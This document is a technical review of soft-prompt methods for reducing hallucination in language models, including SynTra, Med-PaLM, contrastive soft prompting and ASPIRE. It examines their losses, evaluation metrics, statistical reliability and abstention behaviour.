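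The soft prompt's advantage over full fine-tuning also depends on Orca. With reference data, the two methods gave Vicuna almost the same average, and full fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks. Jones and colleagues copied their fine-tuning settings from earlier work instead of searching for good ones, and they did not test LoRA, so it is unclear whether a soft prompt suits this purpose especially well or whether other lightweight methods would work equally well.

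### Inventing less or saying less

A model can also hallucinate less by leaving things out. A clinical report that mentions only a cough has little to get wrong, but it is not much use to a doctor.

To test for this, Jones and colleagues used medical software to find entities such as symptoms, diagnoses, medicines and quantities in the clinical reports. They called an entity grounded if it also appeared in the conversation and ungrounded otherwise. Both counts should fall by a similar proportion if a model merely wrote less, but the ungrounded count should fall by a much larger proportion if it invented less.

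| Model | Version | Grounded entities per report | Ungrounded entities per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Original | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| | Soft prompt, names + reference | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna | Original | 17.6 | 9.4 |
| | Soft prompt, names + reference | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| | Full fine-tuning, names | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Orca's output contained 1.4% fewer grounded entities and 19.2% fewer ungrounded ones. If Orca had left out 1.4% of all entities at random, the ungrounded count would have fallen only from 9.9 to about 9.8, so almost all of the reduction was specific to ungrounded entities.

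The result for Vicuna is more mixed. It lost 14.8% of its grounded entities, and random omission at that rate would have reduced its ungrounded count from 9.4 to about 8.0. The count fell to 6.3, so saying less could explain nearly half of the reduction. Full fine-tuning on names alone made Vicuna's reports almost useless, with 0.2 grounded entities each.

These counts are only a rough measure of invention. Orca's original reports had almost ten ungrounded entities on average, yet GPT-4 found nothing unsupported in more than half of the reports. Some of these entities may be correct paraphrases, such as "hypertension" where the patient spoke of high blood pressure. The software also makes mistakes, such as finding the body part "rib" inside the word "prescribe".

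The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Jones and colleagues trained Vicuna's soft prompt on names alone, the number of ungrounded entities halved to 4.7 per report, but the share of reports in which GPT-4 found a hallucination rose from 50.2% to 83.1%. A shorter report can still contain an error, and GPT-4 may also have flagged statements that the entity software does not cover.

For the other two tasks, Jones and colleagues compared the models' wording with answers written by people. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With the full method, Orca's score rose from 25.3 to 29.7 on search answers and stayed about the same on meeting summaries. This suggests that the answers did not get worse, but they could still have become shorter, since cutting unnecessary text can raise the overlap with a concise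 human answer. The paper does not report the lengths, so only the clinical reports provide evidence that Orca invented less without saying much less.

### Misleading regularities in the training task

Reference data made a large difference to Vicuna. Without it, the soft prompt raised the average hallucination rate to 48.3%. Jones and colleagues attribute the increase to features that distinguish right from wrong answers in the artificial task but not in real ones.

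They give line breaks as an example. Correct answers to the name task are a single line of names separated by commas, so line breaks occur only in wrong answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by discouraging line breaks, which has nothing to do with accuracy. On a real task, a model that avoids line breaks might write "The items are:" and then stop instead of starting a list.

Vicuna's clinical reports fit this explanation. Originally, 83.1% of them contained a line break. After training on names alone, only 28.5% did, although the task requires four sections. Adding reference data raised the share to 57.0% and reduced the hallucination rate to 42.3%, below the original model's.

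However, line breaks can't explain Orca's results. Reference data reduced its hallucination rate from 44.8% to 28.6%, even though its clinical reports contained line breaks about equally often without reference data (86.5%) and with it (88.4%). Jones and colleagues treat line breaks as one visible example of a misleading feature and expect reference data to counteract others too. This is plausible, but they do not identify which feature mattered for Orca.

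They also suspect that full fine-tuning exploits such features more than a soft prompt does. Full fine-tuning did better on the name task but often worse on the real tasks, and after fine-tuning on names alone, neither model produced any line breaks in its search answers. A soft prompt's limited influence may therefore be an advantage when the training task differs from the real one, because it has fewer ways to fit the quirks of the training task. This can't be the whole explanation either, because with reference data, the fine-tuned Orca used line breaks in 77.8% of its clinical reports and still hallucinated in 47.0%, as often as the original.

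The KL penalty preserves whatever the original model would output on the reference prompts, including any inventions. Jones and colleagues considered this risk and saw no sign that it caused problems, presumably because the original models rarely invented much when answering questions about a short passage.

### Med-PaLM's medical answers

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) describes a soft prompt that Google researchers trained for a much larger model, Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The prompt adapted Flan-PaLM to answer medical questions from the public, and the researchers called the result Med-PaLM. Unlike the models in the SynTra experiments, Med-PaLM had no document to draw on when it answered.

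Five clinicians wrote answers to a sample of questions and discarded any question they could not answer ideally, for instance because the necessary facts were unknown. This left 40 examples according to the preprint and 65 according to the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). The soft prompt had 100 vectors of 18,432 numbers each, 1.84 million in total, or about 0.0003% of the model's size. Training took 200 steps with 32 examples each, so if there were 40 examples, the model processed each one about 160 times. A clinician then ranked sample answers from different training runs to choose the best version.

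Singhal and colleagues call this method instruction prompt tuning. The soft prompt comes first, followed by written instructions, worked examples or both, and then the question. They added the soft prompt because Flan-PaLM had shown serious weaknesses with written examples alone.

Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing where each answer came from, with one clinician per answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted each description, according to the journal version.

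| Clinicians' rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Answers by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Omits important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Contains information that is wrong or unsuitable for some group of patients | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

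Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians on the first four ratings, but it did slightly worse than Flan-PaLM on incorrect content. The difference of 2.6 points is only three or four answers out of 140, so it could be chance. Med-PaLM did better than Flan-PaLM on a related rating in the preprint. Clinicians saw evidence of an incorrectly recalled or irrelevant fact in 23.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 16.9% of Med-PaLM's and 3.6% of those written by clinicians. The difference between the two models could again be chance. Neither rating clearly shows that the soft prompt reduced false statements, and Med-PaLM did far worse than the clinicians on both.

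Singhal and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt led to more detailed answers, which omit less but leave more room for mistakes. The problem with Vicuna was the opposite, since part of the improvement came from answers that contained less information.

If they are right, Med-PaLM might have made fewer errors per statement even though as many of its answers contained an error. Suppose Flan-PaLM's answers had five statements each and Med-PaLM's had ten, and that each model's statements were all equally and independently likely to be wrong. The share of answers with incorrect content would then imply an error rate of about 3.5% per statement for Flan-PaLM and 2.1% for Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues did not count statements, so we don't know whether Med-PaLM's error rate per statement was lower. But for a patient who acts on the whole answer, the chance that it contains an error may matter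 more than the error rate per statement.

The large fall in potentially harmful answers is compatible with an unchanged rate of incorrect content. An answer about chest pain can be dangerous without containing a false sentence if it leaves out when to call an ambulance. The soft prompt may have reduced harm mainly by making such omissions rarer.

Med-PaLM's soft prompt probably did not add much medical knowledge, since its few dozen training examples could show the model what a good answer looks like but could hardly teach it medicine. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues trained a different soft prompt on multiple-choice questions, and the model scored 67.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM without that prompt. This fits the view that soft prompts mostly bring out what a model can already do.

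### Med-PaLM 2 and more recent methods

For the next version, Med-PaLM 2, Google fine-tuned a newer base model, PaLM 2, instead of using a soft prompt (*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). The training data included 193,000 multiple-choice questions but only 64 questions with long answers, about as many as for the original Med-PaLM. The researchers weighted the long answers to make up a quarter of the training mixture.

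Physicians compared the two versions on about 1,050 questions. They judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of cases and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Med-PaLM 2 had this slightly lower rate despite writing longer answers, with a median of 794 characters on a set of 140 questions, compared with 566 for Med-PaLM and 338 for physicians. Physicians also rated it better than Med-PaLM on the other eight measures, including omissions and possible harm. But the base model, the training method and the data all changed, so the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning works better than a soft prompt.

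Few researchers seem to have followed up on SynTra. *TrueBrief* (2026) reviews methods for reducing hallucination and names two studies that used prompt tuning, SynTra and one other, both from 2023. *TrueBrief* itself uses preference fine-tuning to make small models' summaries more faithful. Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, so the model can learn from the contrast between a supported summary and an unsupported one. SynTra avoids the need for such pairs by using lists of names.

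Another approach checks the text while the model is writing it. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a 1-billion-parameter checker to judge whether the source document supports the text so far, and favours continuations that pass. "Prefix" here means the unfinished text, not a soft prompt. The method raised the faithfulness of a 3-billion-parameter model's news summaries by about 6 points on each of two datasets. However, a 1-billion-parameter model took up to 2.9 times as long to write its summaries with this method. SynTra's ten vectors add very little computation, although the two methods' scores are not comparable because the models, documents and graders differ.

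Siddiqui and colleagues ran the closest recent experiment with soft prompts. They used newer models but tested answers from memory, not summaries of supplied text. It is therefore unclear whether SynTra's gains on clinical reports would carry over to current models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that the name task trains against.

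## Can one soft prompt reduce wrong answers without losing right ones?

On Gemma, one soft prompt seems to reduce wrong answers slightly without losing right ones. The prompt that Siddiqui and colleagues trained reduced the share of wrong answers on all five of their test sets, by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.9 points. On Llama 3.1, the average changes were larger, but wrong answers became more common on two test sets and correct answers became less common on a third. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

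Siddiqui and colleagues call their method Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting. It is "contrastive" because part of the training data pairs a true answer with a false answer to the same question.

### The training loss

The contrastive part of the data has 8,600 questions. Of these, 8,000 come from HaluEval, a benchmark with plausible, automatically generated false answers, and 600 come from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to attract common misconceptions. The loss for each question is:

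L = (1 − μ) · CE(a) + μ · CE(f) − λ · CE(h) + β · KL

Here a is an abstention such as "I don't know", f is the true answer and h is the false one. Each term has a different purpose:

- **The first two terms** set the balance between abstaining and answering. For Gemma, μ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over the first 60% of training and then stays there. Training therefore favours abstention at first and true answers later.
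- **The third term** makes the false answer less probable. Its weight λ is 1 for Gemma and 0.7 for Llama.
- **The KL penalty** discourages large departures from the original model. Its weight β is 1 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama.

The invented three-token example about Australia's capital, in which the bare model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, shows how the balance shifts. With Gemma's settings, the contrastive loss comes to:

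| | Start of training (μ = 0.4) | End of training (μ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| Soft prompt A (mostly "Canberra") | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Soft prompt B (mostly "I don't know") | 0.02 | 1.47 |

At the start of training, abstaining has a slightly lower loss than answering correctly, but by the end it is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues hope the model will first learn to abstain instead of answering falsely, and then learn to answer correctly where it can.

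The other part of the data consists of 27,000 TriviaQA questions, each with a true answer but no false answer or abstention target. The utility loss for these questions, CE(f) + β · KL, is meant to preserve the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. Its KL penalty is much heavier than the one used for the first part of the data, with a β of 3.8 for Gemma and 7 for Llama.

### Two weaknesses in the loss

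The loss does not distinguish questions the model should decline from those it should answer, because every contrastive question has both "I don't know" and the true answer as targets, whether or not the model knows the answer. The model could still learn to abstain selectively. If every answer were a single token, the first two terms at μ = 0.9 would be lowest with a probability of 0.1 on "I don't know" and 0.9 on the true answer. Siddiqui and colleagues always let the model output its most probable token, so a model with 10% on "I don't know" would abstain if it spread its guesses over twenty dates, none above 5%, but answer if it gave a single date 60%. This selectivity would depend on the model's existing uncertainty, and the loss does not measure whether that uncertainty is accurate.

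The penalty on false answers also has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.0001 lowers the third term by 8.5. The KL penalty offsets little of this, because removing "Sydney" completely and sharing its probability proportionally between the other two tokens adds only 0.69. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by suppressing an answer that the model would no longer give. The low learning rate and short training probably limited this.

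Suppressing one false answer doesn't necessarily make the true one more likely, either, since the probability can move to another false answer. The soft prompt may also learn to avoid a superficial feature of the false answers, such as their length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines methods for detecting hallucinations, found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, including in HaluEval. A soft prompt could therefore reduce the loss partly by favouring short answers, much as SynTra's soft prompt for Vicuna apparently learned to avoid line breaks. This could happen even if the cross-entropy is averaged over each answer's tokens.

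### Results on five test sets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the soft prompts on new questions from HaluEval and TruthfulQA and on three datasets they had not used for training. WebQuestions contains questions people typed into Google, MedHallu covers medical research, and SimpleQA's questions were designed to be hard for GPT-4.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each reply with the reference answer and labelled it correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives the percentages without and with the soft prompt. The last column is a combined score that Siddiqui and colleagues use to rank methods.

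| Model | Test set | Wrong | Abstained | Correct | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | HaluEval | 58.0 → 55.0 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 38.0 → 39.0 | 38.8 → 40.2 |
| | TruthfulQA | 67.7 → 65.9 | 1.4 → 2.8 | 30.9 → 31.3 | 31.1 → 31.8 |
| | WebQuestions | 40.0 → 37.3 | 5.0 → 6.7 | 55.0 → 56.0 | 56.4 → 57.9 |
| | MedHallu | 62.0 → 57.7 | 9.0 → 12.7 | 29.0 → 29.7 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| | SimpleQA | 87.2 → 86.3 | 3.8 → 3.3 | 9.0 → 10.3 | 9.2 → 10.5 |
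| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluEval | 59.7 → 60.7 | 6.3 → 1.3 | 34.0 → 38.0 | 35.1 → 38.3 |
| | TruthfulQA | 76.5 → 71.4 | 1.4 → 3.7 | 22.1 → 24.9 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
| | WebQuestions | 52.0 → 41.3 | 3.0 → 7.0 | 45.0 → 51.7 | 45.7 → 53.5 |
| | MedHallu | 67.3 → 64.3 | 10.7 → 16.7 | 22.0 → 19.0 | 23.2 → 20.7 |
| | SimpleQA | 90.7 → 92.0 | 2.7 → 0.7 | 6.7 → 7.3 | 6.8 → 7.4 |

On Gemma, extra abstentions explain only part of the improvement. If Gemma without the soft prompt had declined more questions at random until it abstained as often as it did with the prompt, its wrong answers would have fallen by about 1 point on average, and it would have lost some correct answers too. With the soft prompt, wrong answers fell by 2.5 points and correct answers rose slightly. But Gemma still answered more than half of the questions wrong on four of the five test sets.

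Llama abstained less on HaluEval and SimpleQA, although the method aims to encourage abstention. On HaluEval, it almost stopped abstaining. Its wrong answers rose by one point, but its correct answers rose by four, which is still a net improvement for most purposes. On SimpleQA, abstentions fell by 2 points, and wrong answers made up two thirds of the difference. The training schedule may have contributed. For Llama, μ reached 1 after 70% of training, so the contrastive loss no longer rewarded "I don't know" for the rest of the run. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama abstained more often on the other three test sets.

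MedHallu is the only test set where correct answers fell. If it has 300 questions, which fits the percentages, Llama abstained 18 more times and gave 9 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer correct ones. Abstaining at random would have removed about 14 wrong answers and 4 correct ones, so the extra abstentions were no better than chance at removing wrong answers, and perhaps worse. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the contrastive training may interact differently with Llama on specialised medical material, but they did not investigate this.

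### How the F-score rewards guessing

Siddiqui and colleagues emphasise the F-score, on which their soft prompt ranked first in nine of the ten comparisons. The score comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those the model attempted. With c correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, this simplifies to:

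F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

An abstention adds 1 to the denominator and a wrong answer adds 2, so the score does penalise wrong answers more. But the difference is small. Suppose a model replaces one abstention with a guess that has a probability p of being right. Call the original denominator D. Whatever the outcome, the denominator becomes D + 1, while the numerator rises by 2p on average. The guess therefore raises the expected score if:

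2(c + p) / (D + 1) > 2c / D

Multiplying out gives p > c/D. Since c/D is half of F, guessing raises the expected F whenever the chance of being right exceeds F/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the same threshold applies to the ordinary F1 score, which is common in classification.

Bare Gemma scores 38.8 on HaluEval, so a guess is worthwhile there if it has more than about a 19% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, where Gemma scores 9.2, the threshold is below 5%. The lower a model's score, the less likely a guess needs to be right to be worthwhile.

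Wei and colleagues point out that a model scoring below 50% should guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, and Siddiqui and colleagues repeat this warning. The warning is correct but understates the problem, because guesses that are much less likely to be right also raise the score.

Models with nearly the same F-score can differ greatly in reliability. Per 100 HaluEval questions, bare Gemma gave 38 correct and 58 wrong answers and abstained on 4. A model with 34 correct answers, 41 wrong ones and 25 abstentions would have practically the same F-score. It would give 17 fewer wrong answers but also 4 fewer correct ones, which many users would prefer, especially in medicine. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that very different behaviour can produce the same score and suggest weighting errors by how harmful they are in each application.

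### The same results with a stricter score

A simple alternative is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for a benchmark of 6,000 questions, although answers can also be graded "partially correct", which counts as zero. The F-score penalizes a wrong answer on HaluEval only about a quarter as much as it rewards a correct one.

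The table shows the stricter score, calculated from the published percentages. It includes three kinds of written instruction. The first is the one-sentence "I don't know" instruction. The second, EmoPrompt, uses emotionally worded phrases, and its score is an average over 11 of them. The third, Plan-and-Solve, is an instruction to make a plan and follow it step by step.

| Model | Test set | Bare | "I don't know" | EmoPrompt | Plan-and-Solve | Soft prompt |
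|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | HaluEval | −20.0 | −18.7 | −20.3 | −19.0 | **−16.0** |
| | TruthfulQA | −36.9 | −46.5 | −40.2 | −58.0 | **−34.6** |
| | WebQuestions | 15.0 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 6.7 | **18.7** |
| | MedHallu | −33.0 | −40.0 | −35.3 | −48.0 | **−28.0** |
| | SimpleQA | −78.2 | −76.7 | −74.7 | **−71.7** | −76.0 |
| Llama | HaluEval | −25.7 | −24.3 | −33.0 | **−18.3** | −22.7 |
| | TruthfulQA | −54.4 | −52.5 | −54.6 | −69.7 | **−46.5** |
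| | WebQuestions | −7.0 | −2.3 | 0.1 | 9.7 | **10.3** |
| | MedHallu | −45.3 | **−32.0** | −41.3 | −37.3 | −45.3 |
| | SimpleQA | −84.0 | −85.3 | −85.7 | **−81.7** | −84.7 |

The soft prompt still beats using no prompt in eight of the ten comparisons, so that advantage does not come from the choice of score. But it ranks first in only six comparisons instead of nine, and only twice on Llama.

This score also has a drawback, because a model that never answers would score zero and beat every version of both models on every test set except WebQuestions. Jackson and colleagues note the same problem in their benchmark, where total abstention would have ranked fourth among 36 models. No single number replaces the three separate percentages, but reporting two scores that penalize guessing differently would at least show when a ranking depends on the penalty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set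 of factuality benchmarks, still reports the F-score as a secondary measure alongside accuracy.

### Why the written instructions were weak rivals

Siddiqui and colleagues used the pretrained version of Gemma, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes separate pretrained and instruction-tuned versions and says the later training significantly improved instruction following. The Llama model was also the pretrained version, since they list it as Llama-3.1-8B and describe their starting models as pretrained.

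The "I don't know" instruction is a poor test of written prompts because a pretrained model processes it as more text to continue. It raised Gemma's abstentions by at most 6 points, and lowered them on MedHallu. It had a larger effect on Llama in one case, raising abstentions on MedHallu from 10.7% to 37.3%.

Models with instruction training can respond far more strongly to written instructions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all with some instruction training. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Moon's wording and questions differ from those of Siddiqui and colleagues, and abstaining on 91% of questions is rarely useful. But the result suggests that the weak effect on Gemma was due more to the choice of model than to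 a general limit of written instructions.

The soft prompt also had an advantage in format, because its training data of questions and short answers could teach a pretrained model to answer briefly and stop. The judge counted off-topic replies as wrong, so a soft prompt that merely prevented them would appear to reduce hallucinations. Llama's results on WebQuestions suggest this may have happened. The soft prompt raised correct answers from 45.0% to 51.7%, but Plan-and-Solve, a general instruction to plan, reached 50.3% without training and left slightly fewer wrong answers. The bare model therefore probably already had the information to answer many of these questions.

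Siddiqui and colleagues did not compare their soft prompts with putting a few worked examples in the input. That would have been a stronger baseline, because worked examples show a pretrained model both the format and when to write "I don't know". Siddiqui and colleagues also picked their best soft prompt but averaged EmoPrompt over all 11 phrases. Anyone using EmoPrompt would pick the phrase that worked best.

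### The size of the effects

It is unclear how many questions these percentages are based on. Siddiqui and colleagues say they used 500 questions from each dataset, except for TruthfulQA, where they used 217. With 500 questions, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, but many of the published figures are not. For example, Gemma's 37.33% wrong answers on WebQuestions would be 186.65 questions out of 500, but it matches 112 out of 300. Most of the other figures also fit 300 questions.

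Some comparisons apparently used different numbers of questions for different methods. On SimpleQA, Gemma's percentages without the soft prompt are possible with 500 questions but not 300, while its percentages with the soft prompt are possible with 300 but not 500. On TruthfulQA, the Plan-and-Solve figures fit a total of 300 questions, more than the 217 set aside for testing. These mismatches could be reporting errors or results left over from earlier runs. Some of the methods may not have answered the same questions, which matters when the differences between their scores are so small.

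For TruthfulQA, the other percentages convert to whole-number counts out of 217. Bare Gemma gave 147 wrong answers, 3 abstentions and 67 correct answers. With the soft prompt, it gave 143 wrong answers (4 fewer), 6 abstentions (3 more) and 68 correct answers (1 more).

Siddiqui and colleagues give no margins of error, so the standard errors here are calculated from their percentages. The standard error of a percentage p from n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.2 points for Gemma's wrong answers on TruthfulQA. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is 4.5 points, which is larger than the fall of 1.8 points.

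That test is too pessimistic if both versions answered the same questions. A question that both get wrong adds nothing to the difference, so only questions whose label changed contribute noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason and gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on one question. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in wrong answers from 67% to 65%, δ is 0.02, and the required number depends on how the test is run:

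- With different questions for each version, V is 0.67 × 0.33 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.45. Each version would need about 8,800 questions.
- With the same questions, V is roughly the share of answers that change between wrong and not wrong. If a tenth of them change, about 2,000 questions would be enough.

The figure of a tenth is an assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that V is often close to p(1 − p). Here that would be 0.22, which would require about 4,300 questions. A soft prompt trained with a KL penalty probably changes fewer answers than switching to another model, so the true number may well be closer to 2,000. SimpleQA alone has 4,326 questions, so a large enough test was possible.

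The results look more convincing when averaged across the five test sets. If Gemma answered the same questions with and without the soft prompt, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.8 points, assuming a tenth of the labels changed, or 1.2 points by Wang's rule. Wrong answers fell by 2.5 points on average, which would be two to three standard errors and is probably more than chance. Correct answers rose by 0.9 points on average, which would be about one standard error or less. It is therefore reasonable to think that the soft prompt slightly reduced Gemma's wrong answers without a large loss of correct ones, but not that it increased the correct ones.

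The clearest individual result for wrong answers is Llama's 10.7-point drop on WebQuestions. The standard error of that drop is only about 4 points, even if the two results being compared are treated as separate samples.

But all of these figures could be too favourable because of how Siddiqui and colleagues chose their settings. They mention validation subsets for choosing the best soft prompt, but they also say they used one fixed subset of each dataset for all methods and trial settings. So they probably chose the soft prompt and reported its results using the same questions. If ten soft prompts were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 3 points better than it was, which is more than Gemma's average improvement.

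### Removing parts of the loss

Siddiqui and colleagues trained four more soft prompts for Gemma, each with one part of the loss left out, to test whether that part was useful. The table shows their TruthfulQA results, converted into numbers of questions.

| Version | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare Gemma | 147 | 3 | 67 |
| Full method | 143 | 6 | 68 |
| Fixed μ instead of a gradual shift | 155 | 4 | 58 |
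| No KL penalties | 151 | 6 | 60 |
| No utility loss | 146 | 4 | 67 |
| No contrastive loss | 152 | 4 | 61 |

The full method did best, and Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that its parts work together, but the evidence for this is weak. Dropping the utility loss, and with it all 27,000 trivia questions, changed the number of correct answers by one. Keeping μ fixed had the largest effect, with 12 more wrong answers and 10 fewer correct ones, which may be more than chance. But Siddiqui and colleagues chose the other settings for the full method and reused them for the reduced versions, which might have done better with their own settings.

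Three of the four reduced versions also did worse than using no soft prompt, so a plausible-looking loss can make a model less accurate. The gap between the full method and the model without a soft prompt is smaller than the differences between training runs in this table.

Repeating the full method would show how much of this variation is due to chance. Each soft prompt in the study seems to come from a single training run, although soft prompts can vary a good deal with their starting values. Five runs with different random seeds, tested on a few thousand questions not used to choose the settings, would give a much clearer answer.

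### Missing comparisons

Siddiqui and colleagues compare their soft prompt with LoRA and full fine-tuning only by the number of trained parameters. They argue that written prompts are the fairest comparison because they also leave the model's weights unchanged. But someone who can train a soft prompt can usually also train LoRA with the same loss and data. Without comparing their performance, we can't tell whether the small improvement comes from the soft prompt or the loss, or whether LoRA would achieve more.

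They also did not compare the soft prompt with making the model abstain when its own confidence falls below a threshold. All five test sets consist of questions with short reference answers, so the results do not show whether the soft prompt affects longer writing, reasoning, programming or refusal of harmful requests.

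## Can a soft prompt teach a model when not to answer?

A soft prompt can make it easier to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, at least on questions like those it was trained on. The best evidence comes from ASPIRE, a 2023 method that trains one soft prompt to improve a model's answers and another to check them. It worked on three datasets, but the models tested were small and old by current standards. Researchers have since taught larger models to abstain through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but no study seems to have compared those methods with soft prompts on the same model.

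### Two abilities and how to measure them

To abstain well, a system must tell its right answers from its wrong ones and decline a suitable number of questions. These are separate abilities, since even declining at random reduces the number of errors.

In selective prediction, the model answers every question, and software gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those below a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the coverage, or the share of questions answered, but not how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. With the contrastive soft prompt that Siddiqui and colleagues trained, the model itself outputs "I don't know". There is no threshold to adjust, so the coverage on a given set of questions is fixed.

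Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and the software ranks the answers from most to least confident:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy so far | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 60% |

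Plotting the last row against the coverage gives the accuracy–coverage curve. The area under this curve, AUACC, is roughly the average of the ten accuracies, or 81%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and if the right answer scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

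AUACC also rises when the model answers more questions correctly. A model that gets 90% of questions right has an expected AUACC of 90% even with random scores, while the model in the table would reach only 89% with a perfect ranking. AUROC is therefore a better measure of how well a method distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

### How ASPIRE works

*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes ASPIRE, which is built from two soft prompts of 50 vectors each. We call these the answering prompt and the checking prompt.

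1. They place the answering prompt before the question and train it with cross-entropy on questions with known answers.
2. The model, with this prompt attached, generates ten likely answers to each training question. A program labels an answer right if its wording closely matches the reference answer, and wrong otherwise.
3. They freeze the answering prompt and place the checking prompt after the answer. Training raises the probability that the next word is "correct" after a right answer and "wrong" after a wrong one.
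4. When a user asks a question, the software generates an answer, attaches the checking prompt and calculates a confidence score:

score = 0.75 · ln f + 0.25 · ln P("correct")

Here f is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens, and P("correct") is the probability of "correct" normalized over "correct" and "wrong".

For example, one of their models answered "Vitamin C" when asked which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting. The right answer is vitamin K. Suppose f is 0.8 for this answer, which suggests fairly high confidence. If P("correct") is 0.9, the score is −0.19, but if it is 0.1, the score is −0.74. With a threshold of −0.5, the software would show the answer in the first case and output "I don't know" in the second.

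### Why the position matters

The checking prompt can't alter the answer, because the software attaches the prompt after the answer is complete. In a left-to-right model, the internal values for the question and answer stay the same, so the software can reuse them and process only the 50 extra vectors. If the soft prompt comes before the question instead, training it to encourage caution can also change which answer the model gives, for better or worse.

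A checking prompt can flag a wrong answer but can't correct it, and the software has to hold back the whole answer until the check is complete.

Trained vectors in front of the question can also help check a finished answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) combined a few trained vectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values at one position, in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They tried the vectors at the beginning, the end and both ends of the text, and the beginning worked best in six of nine cases. Vectors there can affect how the model processes the whole question and answer, which may make errors easier to detect. However, the software has to process the answer a second time, because it can't reuse the values it computed while generating it.

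### ASPIRE's results

Chen and colleagues tested ASPIRE on three datasets. CoQA and SQuAD contain questions about a supplied passage, while TriviaQA requires the model to answer from memory. The table shows percentages for OPT-2.7B, the largest model they adapted. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Measure | Set-up | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
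|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Bare model | 60.68 | 21.38 | 35.95 |
| | Answering prompt | 80.45 | 29.21 | 83.27 |
| AUACC | Bare model, semantic entropy | 76.31 | 40.72 | 51.53 |
| | Answering prompt, semantic entropy | 91.23 | 53.58 | 93.21 |
| | Both prompts | 92.63 | 55.06 | 94.73 |
| AUROC | Bare model, semantic entropy | 70.96 | 78.06 | 68.40 |
| | Answering prompt, semantic entropy | 74.61 | 81.55 | 76.53 |
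| | Both prompts | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

The checking prompt raised the AUROC on CoQA from 74.61% to 80.25%, which means that a wrong answer outranked a right one in about 20% of pairs, down from about 25%. ASPIRE also avoids generating ten extra answers.

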